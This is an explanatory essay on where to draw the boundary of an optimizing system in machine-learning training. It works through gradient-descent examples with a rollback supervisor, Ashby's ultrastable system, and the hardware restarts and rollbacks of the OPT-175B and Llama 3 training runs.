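# Drawing the boundary of the optimizing system in machine learning training

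## Optimizing systems and the parts of a training setup

Training a machine learning model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a body of data. A training run for a large language model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. Many runs end with a usable model even though processors fail, the measured error jumps, and engineers discover that they chose a bad setting along the way.

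Some part of the setup supplies that resilience, and the candidates include the update rule, the loss function, the data supply, the checkpointing system, and the people who monitor the run. Which one we identify as the source depends heavily on where we draw the boundary of the system. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of states to a small set of end states, and still does so when something disturbs it. This definition makes the question precise enough to test on cases.

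### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable constants are called weights. They start out random, and training changes them a little at a time. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion weights.

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes two passes in each training step. In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and compares each prediction with the right answer. The loss is the total discrepancy over the batch. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. In the backward pass, the program works out how each weight should change to reduce the loss.

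What the backward pass computes is the gradient: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update rule is the formula that turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, steps downhill:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) stands for the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Large language models usually get a more elaborate rule called AdamW:

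w(t+1) = w(t) − η [ m(t) / (√v(t) + ε) + λ w(t) ]

The term m(t) is a running average of recent gradients and v(t) is a running average of their squares, so a weight with consistently large gradients does not take correspondingly large steps. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The two averages make up the optimizer state, which takes up about twice as much space as the weights, according to Foreman's talk *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026). A run that loses its optimizer state cannot continue exactly as before, even if every weight is intact.

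The examples arrive as a data stream. Foreman's team converts more than 2 trillion tokens of text into files and draws every batch from many collections in the same proportions. Training on one collection after another would be simpler, but the model would forget the early ones, and the team would also have to tune the order of the text.

Hyperparameters are settings that the update rule uses or works under but does not learn. The learning rate is the standard example. If it is too low, the model learns slowly. Past a certain point, the gradients overflow, the loss becomes "not a number", and training cannot continue. Foreman recommends trying a range of values on a short run of a few hundred steps, then picking one just below that point.

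The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. Setting it incorrectly can hurt a model's performance, as happened with SmolLM3. The engineers had split the model's weight matrices across several processors, each of which should have had its own seed. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of the project, all the processors had the same seed. After 1 trillion of its 11 trillion training tokens, the model was doing worse than the team expected, so the engineers traced the fault and restarted the run. Gradient descent had not made up for the seeding error over those trillion tokens.

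A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run. Foreman's checkpoints hold the weights, the optimizer state, the step number, the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. A checkpoint for a model with 20 billion weights is 232 gigabytes. An ordinary save stops training for about 24 seconds, and a reload takes about a minute.

A restart resumes training from the latest checkpoint, while a rollback resumes from an earlier one and discards the steps taken after it. Engineers may want to roll back after a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may or may not recover on its own. Hugging Face also uses "restarted" to describe SmolLM3's training, but there it means starting over from the beginning.

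The training setup also includes people. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. They decide whether to train a model, how large to make it and what data to train it on. Their rule is to change a proven recipe only after a test shows that the change improves the model, or makes it cheaper or more stable without significantly harming its performance. Each test is a small training run whose result shapes the big one. This testing is an outer loop, a slower process that changes or selects whole runs according to their results. The work continues after the main run starts, and Foreman describes a run as something "you babysit for weeks".

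### The definition and its three measures

Flint's basic example of an optimizing system is a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if something nudges it on the way down. The set of starting states from which the system reaches its end states is the basin of attraction, and the small set of end states is the target set ("target configuration set" in his wording). A perturbation is a disturbance that occurs while the system is moving, and an optimizing system keeps heading for the same target set in spite of it. Billiard balls fail this condition because moving one in mid-play changes where they come to rest.

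Two features of the definition matter for training. First, a target set can have many members. A young tree that loses a branch will still become a full-grown tree, though a different one. Training is similar if the target set is all the weights that give a low enough loss, because two runs can reach it with quite different weights. Second, every basin has an edge, and a system pushed past it no longer tends toward the target set. Flint calls this the system's death. A learning rate beyond the cliff pushes a training run out of its basin in this way.

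Every physical system eventually runs out of usable energy, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only about behaviour up to some time T. A training run has a natural T, the point at which its budget of tokens or processor time runs out.

One of his three measures for comparing optimizing systems is robustness, which is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without disrupting its tendency, and the size of the disturbance it can withstand along each. A self-driving car can cope with being on a different part of the road, but perhaps not with a change to the memory that holds its driving code.

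*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes the idea of an optimizing system more precise for a toy world, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern p starts in a surrounding context c, and the grid then runs. The pattern is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if the run reaches P from every c in C. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. An optimizing system is more impressive if C is larger or P is smaller. Under this definition, the claim that "training is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the target and the disturbances.

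Duality is how clearly the part of a system that does the work can be told apart from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, because the robot does the work and the vase is the object. Flint puts a tree at the low end, because no part of it grows the rest. Gradient descent only partly resembles the robot and the vase. If some weights are overwritten, the next step will still reduce the loss, whereas damaging the update rule's code ends the run. But the program computes the gradient by running the examples through the weights it is about to change, so the weights also help produce their own update.

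A system is retargetable if a tiny change can redirect it to a different target set while leaving it just as good at getting there. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different spot in its valley. A tree is in between, since a new leaf shape would require the same genetic edit in all its cells. Training is highly retargetable. If one line of code is changed to reverse the sign of the loss, the same update rule will drive the model towards the worst predictions it can find.

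Krakovna and Kumar suspect that there is a tradeoff between retargetability and robustness. If a small change can redirect a system on purpose, the same change can also happen by accident. They give the example of a Turing machine, which gets a new goal from a new input and so has no protection against surroundings that tamper with its input. A training run is vulnerable to changes in its data stream in the same way.

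This is a working definition. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet.

### A robot, a liver, a tree and a bottle cap

Flint tries the definition on a series of examples, and four of them bear directly on the parts of a training setup.

Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because it can absorb a wider range of disturbances than gravity alone. A barrier across the slope would have stopped the ball for good, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Someone can cut its wires, change one bit in its code, or reverse a sign so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead. Without the robot, very few microscopic changes could have stopped the ball from rolling.

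Recovery machinery in training can cause the failures it is meant to protect against. Foreman's team wanted to save checkpoints in the background so that training need not stop for each one. The first version did not limit how many processors could write at once. On the 20-billion-weight model, running on 512 or more nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster), the writing competed with training traffic on the same network and could bring down the whole job. The fix was to cap the number of simultaneous writers.

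The AI researcher Daniel Filan asks whether a person's liver is an optimizer of bank balances, since someone working to make money would stop making it if their liver were removed. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together are an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing is like asking whether the fuel pump is what really drives a car, and in general the question has no answer.

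If a training run fails when a component is removed, the run needed that component, but this doesn't show that the component does the optimizing. The run would also fail without the update rule, the file system or the electricity supply.

Flint attributes the tree's growth to the cells, soil, water and light that are there now. He doesn't count natural selection as the optimizer, because it may explain how there came to be such a tree but doesn't make this particular tree grow. He rejects DNA as the optimizer too, because a strand of DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell around it.

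The researchers who invented AdamW, and the short test runs that settled the learning rate, helped to produce the starting state of a training run but do not act on the run afterwards. An engineer who lowers the learning rate halfway through does act on it, and may be the same engineer who chose the original rate. The distinction also depends on the period considered. The test runs are part of what drives the process over the six months in which a team develops a model, but they are part of its history if the period starts at the launch of the final run.

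It seems absurd to call a bottle cap an optimizer, but a definition that counted any restriction on where the water in the bottle can go would include it. Flint's definition excludes the cap for two reasons, which he regards as the same reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back.

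A checkpoint on a disk is like a bottle cap in that it preserves a state and moves nothing. Loading it only returns the run to an earlier state. Software that detects a crash and reloads the checkpoint automatically does more, because it restarts a stopped run. But its target set is "the job is running", and a job can keep running while the model gets worse.

### Where to draw the boundary

Flint requires a physically closed system, one that contains both the thing being optimized and whatever is optimizing it. He applies this even to a computer running gradient descent, where it would be natural to consider only the numbers, and defines the system's states as states of the physical machine. Without this requirement, the analyst may study an inert part and leave out whatever is optimizing it.

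He illustrates the point with a building site. If a team of builders is sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, they will tend to build a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders will put it back in the morning. The repair is the system's own behaviour because the system includes the builders. If the system is defined as the timber alone, the same repair is an outside intervention, and the system has no tendency to become a house.

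An engineer's restart is ambiguous in this way. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries and that important quantities change with the choice. For example, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network might include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. They leave open how to choose between such boundaries.

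A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post suggests avoiding the choice of boundary by expanding the system until it includes everything, even the experimenter, so that outside disturbances become inside ones. One of the post's authors doubted that this would work for all disturbances. Even where it does work, a boundary around everything doesn't show which part of a training setup did the repairing, so comparing a few boundaries is more informative.

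Three boundaries for the optimizing system are enough here. The *algorithm boundary* includes the weights, the optimizer state, the update rule, the loss and a fixed data stream. The *pipeline boundary* adds automated data selection, checkpointing, monitors and automated tuning. The *organisation boundary* adds the people who tune, repair, stop, choose and release models.

| Boundary | What it adds | Automatic relaunch after a crash | Restart by an engineer |
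|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | weights, optimizer state, update rule, loss, fixed data stream | outside intervention | outside intervention |
| Pipeline | automated data selection, checkpointing, monitors, tuning | the system's own behaviour | outside intervention |
| Organisation | people who tune, repair, stop, choose and release | the system's own behaviour | the system's own behaviour |

None of the three boundaries is closed in Flint's strict sense. For each, we assume that the hardware works, much as Flint lets the analyst assume a power supply, so a hardware failure counts as a perturbation under all three. The algorithm boundary departs furthest from his advice because it includes the mathematics but not the machine that carries it out. It is still useful because people usually have it in mind when they say that gradient descent is robust.

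An incident from Foreman's talk shows why the choice of boundary matters. On the evening of 23 May 2026, a job on Aurora, Argonne's supercomputer, logged its 37th step with a loss of 11.80 and then logged nothing more, though no process had crashed and there was no error message. After thirty minutes without output, a watchdog program killed the job. A second program classified the failure as a silent hang, swapped one machine for a spare and relaunched the job, all within about four seconds. When the job reached its time limit 21 minutes later, it had got to step 296, with a loss of 5.68, without any human intervention.

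If we draw the boundary around the algorithm, the system stopped at step 37 and something outside it got it running again. The same events count as the system recovering from a disturbance, as an optimizing system should, if we draw the boundary around the pipeline.

Relaunching a job cannot fix every failure. Foreman describes a model with 80 billion weights that broke down within its first 14 steps. Its gradients overflowed under several update rules, which he attributes to the number format at that model size. Relaunching a job does not change its number format or settings, and the relaunch program gives up after two attempts in which the job completes no steps. The team's remedy was to raise the learning rate more slowly at the start and cap the size of the gradients. Because people made these changes, the repair belongs to the system only under the organisation boundary.

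Widening the boundary can change the target set as well as the basin. The training algorithm's target is a low loss on the data it receives. If the system also includes the organisation running the training, the target becomes a model that the organisation is willing to use or release. The wider system can be robust in reaching that target even if the organisation deliberately abandons a run whose loss is still falling.

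### Three questions for every case

The cases that follow run from a program with a single variable to training runs of 2026. They differ too much for one score, but the same three questions apply to each:

1. What did the disturbance hit?
2. Which part restored progress?
3. Which part, if someone altered it, would change where training ends up?

Asking the first question helps prevent vague praise of a setup. A setup that recovers from the loss of a machine may still fail to recover from a bad seed, as SmolLM3's did. In the Aurora incident, the disturbance affected the running job but, as far as we can tell from the record, not the saved state.

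The second is about which part made the difference on the occasion, and being necessary, as a liver is, isn't enough. In the Aurora job, the watchdog and the relaunch program made the difference, but they should get no credit beyond that. The program had no error message to guide it, so it replaced a machine blindly, and a plain relaunch on the same machines might have worked just as well. The update rule caused the later fall in the loss.

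The third question is about retargeting. If the watchdog had waited twenty minutes instead of thirty, the job would have had ten more minutes of training, with no change in what it was learning to do. A different mixture of text would have led to a different model. Foreman's longest run, a 2-billion-weight model trained on 7.77 trillion tokens, went through three mixtures, and both the training loss and the loss on held-out text fell at each change. This shows that the choice of data affects where training ends up in a way that a restart script does not, though some of the drop may only mean that the new text was easier to predict.

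The second and third questions often have different answers, but they can have the same one. For example, an engineer who rolls a run back after a loss spike and lowers the learning rate before resuming has restored progress and may also have changed where training ends up.

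## A worked case of gradient descent with a supervisor

An engineer who rolls a run back and lowers its learning rate does two things at once, and with billions of weights it is hard to tell which of them mattered. With a single weight we can work out both by hand. Call the weight x and let the loss be f(x) = 5x², a bowl whose lowest point is at x = 0. The gradient is 10x, so a step of gradient descent gives

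x(t+1) = x(t) − 10η x(t) = (1 − 10η) x(t)

Every step multiplies x by the same number. If that number is between −1 and 1, x shrinks towards 0, which happens only when η is between 0 and 0.2. At exactly 0.2, x flips between two values forever. Above 0.2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the one before, and the run diverges. In general, descent on a quadratic loss with curvature λ converges only if ηλ is less than 2 (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). Here λ is 10, so η must be less than 0.2.

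Suppose someone sets η to 0.3 and starts at x = 1. Each step multiplies x by −2, so x goes from 1 to −2 to 4, and the loss rises from 5 to 20 to 80.

We now add a supervisor, a small program that keeps a checkpoint of the state with the lowest loss so far. When the loss rises to more than twice the checkpoint's loss, the supervisor reloads the checkpoint and halves η. The first step takes the loss from 5 to 20, so the supervisor resets x to 1 and sets η to 0.15. The multiplier is now −0.5, so the loss falls from 5 to 1.25 to 0.3125, and the run converges. Large runs have loss monitors too, including K2-Horizon, a 2026 run with published logs.

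The halving accounts for nearly all of this. A supervisor that only reloaded would leave the loss alternating between 5 and 20 indefinitely, while one that only halved would continue from x = −2 to 1, −0.5 and 0.25, arriving one step later. Measuring each part's share requires a rule for dividing credit, but the reload plainly wasn't essential here. Neither part affected where the run ended up. If we replace the loss with 5(x − 3)², the same supervisor with the same settings will help the run reach 3.

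### Counting the learning rate as part of the state

If the state is x alone, then at η = 0.15 the basin of attraction contains every x, and at η = 0.3 it contains only x = 0, which is already the minimum. This description cannot include the supervisor, because it holds η fixed and the supervisor changes η.

Let the state be the pair (x, η). The basin of plain descent is every pair with η between 0 and 0.2. With the supervisor, the basin also includes pairs with η = 0.3, 3 or 300, because the supervisor keeps halving η until it falls below 0.2. From η = 1 this takes three halvings, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

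The supervisor still fails to correct a few learning rates. At 0.2 the loss never changes, so the supervisor never acts. It halves rates of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 until they reach 0.2, where they stay. At rates between 0.2 and about 0.241, the loss grows at every step but never doubles in a single step. At 0.22, for example, it goes from 5 to 7.2 to 10.4. The supervisor compares each loss with the loss at the checkpoint, so it acts after the second step. If it compared each loss with the previous one, it would never act and the run would diverge.

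The choice of state also bears on an objection to Flint's definition. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* calls the phrase "despite perturbations" redundant because if a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system will by definition still reach the target. The reviewer is right about disturbances to x. But if the state is x alone, changing η from 0.15 to 0.3 replaces the basin with a different one rather than moving the system to another point within it. The objection therefore holds only for disturbances to quantities that we have counted as part of the state, which depends on where we draw the boundary.

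The supervisor adds a weakness, much as Flint's robot did. Suppose η is 0.15, x has shrunk to 0.01, and something knocks x to 3. Plain descent would bring x back near 0.01 in eight steps. The supervisor restores x at once by reloading, but it also halves η, although η was fine, and it has no rule for raising η again. After ten such false alarms, η is about 0.00015 and each step removes only 0.15% of x. A run with a fixed number of steps could end without x getting much closer to 0.

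The limit on η is much less clean in a real network, because the curvature changes as the weights do. Farid describes earlier work in which Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole data set at every step. The largest curvature rose until it reached 2/η, the point at which a quadratic would start to diverge, and then hovered around it while the loss kept falling, though unevenly. In Farid's own small transformer, several curvatures sat 5% to 14% above that value without the run diverging. Crossing the limit is therefore not enough reason to roll a network back, and the network may do for itself part of what the supervisor does for the quadratic.

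A smaller step isn't always safer, either. Farid trained a tiny network with a separate learning rate for each of its two layers and mapped which pairs of rates let it train and which made it diverge. The border was still jagged at 25 times magnification. Halving the learning rate works so reliably on 5x² partly because the good rates all lie below 0.2.

### Flint's square-root program

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It minimises (x² − 2)² by gradient descent from a starting guess of 1, with a step size of 0.001, and stops when the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁸. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the current guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at √2. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint puts every number the computer can represent into the basin and only √2 into the target set.

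Both halves of that claim are too generous. The gradient is 4x(x² − 2), so one step gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.004 x(t) (x(t)² − 2) = x(t) (1.008 − 0.004 x(t)²)

The multiplier now depends on x. It reaches −1 when x² = 502, at x of about ±22.4, and beyond that every step moves x further from zero. Starting from 23, x goes to −25.5, then 40.5, then about −225, and within ten steps it is too large for the computer to store.

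The target set is wrong because (x² − 2)² has two lowest points, √2 and −√2, with a peak between them at 0. A start at −1 ends at −√2. Nonzero starts within about 15.9 of zero end at the root with the same sign. Beyond that distance, where x² exceeds 252, the multiplier is negative and the first step jumps over zero. A start at 18 goes to −5.2 and ends at −√2, while a start at −18 ends at +√2. Past 21.0, the first jump lands far enough out to cause a second, so a start at 22 goes to −20.4, then to 13.5, and ends at +√2.

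| Starting value | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 0, or within about a billionth of it | where it started, because the gradient is already below the stopping limit |
| up to 15.9 | √2 |
| 15.9 to 21.0 | −√2 |
| 21.0 to 22.4 | √2 or −√2, in ever narrower alternating bands |
| above 22.4 | nowhere; it diverges |

For negative starts, the two roots are swapped. We can repair Flint's claim by putting both roots in the target set and limiting the basin to starts within 22.4 of zero, excluding the sliver around 0. His point about the debugger still holds for moderate disturbances, and that remains an unusual property for a program. But even in eight lines of code with one variable, the basin isn't what it appears to be.

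What does the supervisor do for a start well outside the basin? At x = 50 the loss is 2,498², or about 6.24 million, and the gradient is 499,600. The supervisor tries a step, finds that the loss has more than doubled, reloads x = 50 and halves the step size, three times over:

| Step size | x after one step from 50 | Loss there | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −449.6 | 40.9 billion | reloads and halves |
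| 0.0005 | −199.8 | 1.59 billion | reloads and halves |
| 0.00025 | −74.9 | 31.4 million | reloads and halves |
| 0.000125 | −12.45 | 23,410 | lets the run continue |

From −12.45 the run moves steadily inward (the next value is −11.5) and converges to −√2, the wrong root. Without the supervisor, the run would have diverged.

This time the reload is essential. Without it, the supervisor would halve the step size at x = −449.6, and the next step would land at about 181,000. The overshoot grows roughly with the cube of x, so halving the step size is not enough to correct it. The repair has the same two parts in both examples, but how much each part matters differs between them, and we could not have learned this from the supervisor's code alone.

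The supervisor's settings also decide which root the run reaches, even when they may seem to matter only for recovery. Suppose the supervisor divides the step size by ten instead of two. After one reload the step size is 0.0001, the first step goes from 50 to 0.04, and the run then climbs slowly to +√2.

Even with the supervisor, the basin is limited. For starting points beyond about 10⁷⁷, the loss is too large for the computer to store, so the supervisor cannot compare losses.

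### A supervisor that changes the target

In the square-root program, the supervisor chooses between two points that already minimize the loss. A supervisor can also introduce a target that the training loss doesn't have, without controlling the update rule.

Practitioners often judge a model by its validation loss, which is its loss on examples kept out of training. Let the training loss be x², lowest at 0, and the validation loss (x − 1)², lowest at 1. With η = 0.25, gradient descent on the training loss halves x at every step. The supervisor computes the validation loss after each step and keeps the checkpoint where it is lowest, without interfering with the descent.

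Starting from 4, x passes through 2, 1, 0.5 and so on towards 0. The supervisor keeps x = 1, the best possible value. Starting from 3, x passes through 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, with validation losses of 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.39, so the supervisor keeps 0.75. Starting from −1, x moves to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. Each checkpoint is slightly better than the last, but x never gets past 0, so the validation loss never falls below 1.

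Under the algorithm boundary, the system goes to 0 from every starting point. The pipeline boundary also includes the supervisor, and under it any start above 4/3, however distant, gives a result between 2/3 and 4/3. If the validation loss is lowest at 2 instead, a start at 4 yields 2, even though the training steps are the same. Under this boundary, changing the selection rule can therefore change the run's target, just as changing the training loss can.

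The supervisor can choose only among states that the inner process visits. Smaller steps give it more states to choose from. If each step shrinks x by 10% instead of 50%, a run that starts at 3 passes through 1.046, and the supervisor keeps that instead of 0.75. Changing the percentage doesn't help the run that starts at −1, because x never becomes positive on its way to 0. To get a better result from that run, someone would have to change the start, the loss or the update rule.

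Once the supervisor has saved the run's best state, x = 1, a disturbance to the running copy can't make the saved copy worse. But an earlier disturbance can keep the run from reaching that state. If a disturbance moves the run from 2 to −1, the run never reaches 1, and the supervisor keeps 2.

### Ashby's ultrastable system

The arrangement of a fast process inside a slower one that changes its settings is much older than the training of large networks. In *Design for a Brain*, W. Ross Ashby (1952) wanted to explain how a mechanical nervous system could learn behaviour that suits its surroundings. He started from "essential variables", the quantities an animal must keep within limits to stay alive. Systolic blood pressure is essential because a man will soon die if it falls from 120 to 30, whereas shortening his hair from four inches to one does him no harm.

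Ashby's answer was the ultrastable system. Its main variables interact continuously, while other variables act as settings that stay constant for long periods and then jump. The settings jump when the main variables reach a critical state, which in an animal has to come before the essential variables reach their fatal limits. Each jump changes how the main variables behave, and the jumps stop once the settings keep the system away from the critical states. In the 1960 edition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes, Ashby describes two feedback loops. One runs constantly between the organism and its environment. The other is much slower and changes the settings only when certain variables pass their limits. In the quadratic example, descent is the fast loop, η is the setting, and a doubled loss is the limit.

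Ashby also built one, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the other three a current that depended on its magnet's position. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a stepping switch in its unit moved to the next position and changed the unit's connections. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations, and Ashby filled them with values from a table of random numbers. In one trial on a single unit, he reversed a connection by hand. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved once, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back. He reversed the connection again, and this time three values failed before a fourth brought it back.

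His comparison with an automatic pilot shows what this adds. A correctly connected autopilot levels an aeroplane after every gust. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot will keep making every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its own connections until it hit on some that levelled the aeroplane.

The halving supervisor falls between the two. If we reverse the sign of the update for 5x², each step multiplies x by 1 + 10η, which exceeds 1 for every positive η. The supervisor will reload and halve η forever, because halving a positive number never makes it negative. A supervisor that drew η at random from positive and negative values would eventually pick one between −0.2 and 0, and the run would converge.

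Random trial is slow, however. Ashby calculates that if one setting in ten suits any given environment and finding one takes a second on average, finding a setting that suits twenty environments at once would take 3.2 billion centuries. Halving the step is quick because someone already knew that it was too large, rather than in the wrong direction.

Timing also matters. Ashby had to limit the homeostat's switches to one move every two or three seconds, because recognizing a good setting takes time, but trying a bad one for too long can do serious damage.

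He also anticipated the checkpoint example. If an ultrastable system keeps its input between 0 and 10 and reads an outside quantity a through a link that transmits 5a − 20, it will hold a between 4 and 6. If the link transmits 5a + 5 instead, the same system will hold a between −1 and 1. The goal is therefore set by whoever controls the link, which for the supervisor that keeps checkpoints is the validation loss.

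Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby, gives two readings of whether the slower loop is part of the system. An ultrastable system can be one complex regulator that copes with both frequent small disturbances to its main variables and occasional jumps in its parameters, or it can be a simpler regulator that deals with the small disturbances. In training, the pipeline boundary corresponds to the complex regulator and the algorithm boundary to the simpler one. Ashby thought the line between organism and environment was partly arbitrary. For example, a sculptor's chisel can count as part of what shapes the marble or as part of what the sculptor has to control.

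He applied the same reasoning to people. In one experiment he trained the homeostat himself. Whenever two of its magnets moved in the same direction, he pushed a third past its limit, and after two such punishments the machine settled on the response he wanted. He counted the trainer as part of the system because an obedient assistant or an apparatus following the same rule could have taken his place. He set aside the experimenter's other role, which was deciding beforehand what the rule should be.

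## Restarts by hand and by machine in OPT-175B and Llama 3

Ashby thought an apparatus could replace a trainer, and two of Meta's training runs provide a close parallel. In late 2021, engineers training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, restarted the run by hand dozens of times after hardware failures. For Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, software did nearly all of this work.

In both runs, one broken GPU could stop the whole job. A large run splits each batch across all its GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and they have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Foreman's rule of thumb is that the average time between failures for a job is that of a single node divided by the number of nodes. If each node fails once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes will fail about 44 times a day.

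### Who restarted the job

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that, over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and over 100 hosts (the computers that hold the GPUs) were replaced. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the hosts, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team also estimates that there were 70 or more automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of hosts replaced and the number of manual restarts. This estimate is valid only if a typical restart replaced about one host.

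According to the web page *OPT-175B*, the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and the job was up for only an estimated 52% to 59% of that time. The estimate compares the calendar time with how long the arithmetic should have taken at the run's maximum speed, as given by Zhang and colleagues, so it also counts slow running as downtime.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance or because operators wanted to change the configuration or the data. The other 419 were unexpected, and the team put about 78% of them down to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148, the largest single category. (The report gives this as 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

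The Llama 3 training job needed significant manual intervention only three times. Automation handled the other interruptions, more than 99% of the total, though some may have needed smaller manual work that the report doesn't count. Useful training took up over 90% of the elapsed time. Failures could be hard to notice, because a broken link between GPUs often showed up only as an operation that never finished, without a clear error code. Meta's software monitored the communication between GPUs, ended stalled operations after a time limit, and recorded enough detail for engineers to find the cause quickly.

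| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 992 | about 16,000 |
| Period | two months | 54 days |
| Interruptions | roughly 105 from hardware, partly estimated | 466 from all causes, 419 of them unexpected |
| Manual work | at least 35 restarts | 3 significant interventions |
| Changes of settings after a divergence | many | none |

Llama 3's job stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day, against just under two for OPT, so milder conditions don't explain the fall from 35 to 3. Llama 3 used over 16 times as many GPUs, so its failure rate per GPU was lower, but failures don't seem to rise in proportion to the number of GPUs anyway. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3.

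Under the pipeline boundary, Llama 3's system recovered from nearly all interruptions without human help, while OPT-175B's did so for perhaps two-thirds of hardware failures. The improvement came from Meta moving repairs from people to software, not from any change in how well the training mathematics tolerated a dead GPU.

### The two jobs of a checkpoint

After a hardware fault, reloading a checkpoint restores the run's trajectory because the fault didn't affect the saved weights, optimizer state, position in the data or settings. The run repeats the lost steps and continues as it would have without the fault, apart from small rounding differences. The result doesn't depend on whether an engineer or a program reloads the checkpoint.

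The team behind LLM360's K2, a model with 65 billion weights, used checkpoints in this way. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 GPUs across 60 nodes, with hardware trouble almost every week. When a node failed, the engineers replaced it with one of four spares and relaunched from the most recent checkpoint.

A divergence is different because the run's own dynamics cause it. If the computation were exactly repeatable, reloading the same state with the same settings and data would produce the same divergence, as it did for the reload-only supervisor on 5x². To get past the divergence, someone has to change something, and the run then follows a new trajectory from the checkpoint.

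### What OPT's engineers changed

OPT's planned learning rate was to rise to its maximum over the first 2,000 steps and then decline to a tenth of that over 300 billion tokens. The run didn't keep to this plan. When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, and the job was then able to continue. (Zhang and colleagues call this a restart; in the terms used here it is a rollback.)

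Two warning signs that tended to coincide with divergences helped the OPT-175B team decide how far back to restart training. One was the loss-scaling factor crashing to 0. OPT stored its weights in 16 bits, a format in which very small gradients round to zero, so the program multiplied the loss by this factor before the backward pass and divided the gradients by it afterwards, adjusting the factor as training went on. The other sign was a jump in the size of the final layer's activations, the numbers it outputs.

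The engineers therefore chose checkpoints at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. The second condition depends on what happens after the checkpoint, so a program with access only to the saved state could not have applied it, and someone had to look at how training continued.

Early in the run, the engineers also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole gradient g to a threshold c:

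g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With the threshold c at 1.0, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 3 to a third of its size. The engineers lowered c to 0.3, which shrinks the same gradient to a tenth. AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all of them equally would change almost nothing. But clipping shrinks only gradients longer than c, which keeps a single unusual batch from moving the weights too far. Zhang and colleagues say the lower threshold helped with stability.

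Other attempts had mixed results:

- The engineers replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent, but progress soon levelled off and they switched back.
- They reset the scaling factor, which rescued the run from some divergences but not others.
- They moved to a newer version of Megatron, the software library they were training with, which eased the growth of the activations and also made training faster.

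Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, adds details missing from the paper, in unofficial notes on a talk by its first author, Susan Zhang. Her team had five engineers and about 1,000 GPUs for three months to complete a run that should have taken 33 days of continuous training. The team spent the first month on about ten false starts, and after many of them it returned to an earlier configuration. The changes that the notes list around run 11, the first attempt at a full run, include a different activation function (the simple nonlinear formula inside each layer) and a different way of encoding word positions. These changes are more than repairs because they alter what the network computes from its weights.

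The OPT-175B team had no formal process for systematic experiments and settled most decisions by debate. A rule like "if the loss doubles, reload a checkpoint and halve the learning rate" would fit inside the pipeline boundary, but much of what the engineers did, such as choosing among update rules, software versions and network designs, would not. Google's PaLM team, by contrast, dealt with loss spikes by skipping the batches of text around them.

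The third question is which parts could change where training ends up. The engineers certainly could, because their learning-rate changes clearly affected the model's error on held-out text. Their hardware restarts are not a reason to include them.

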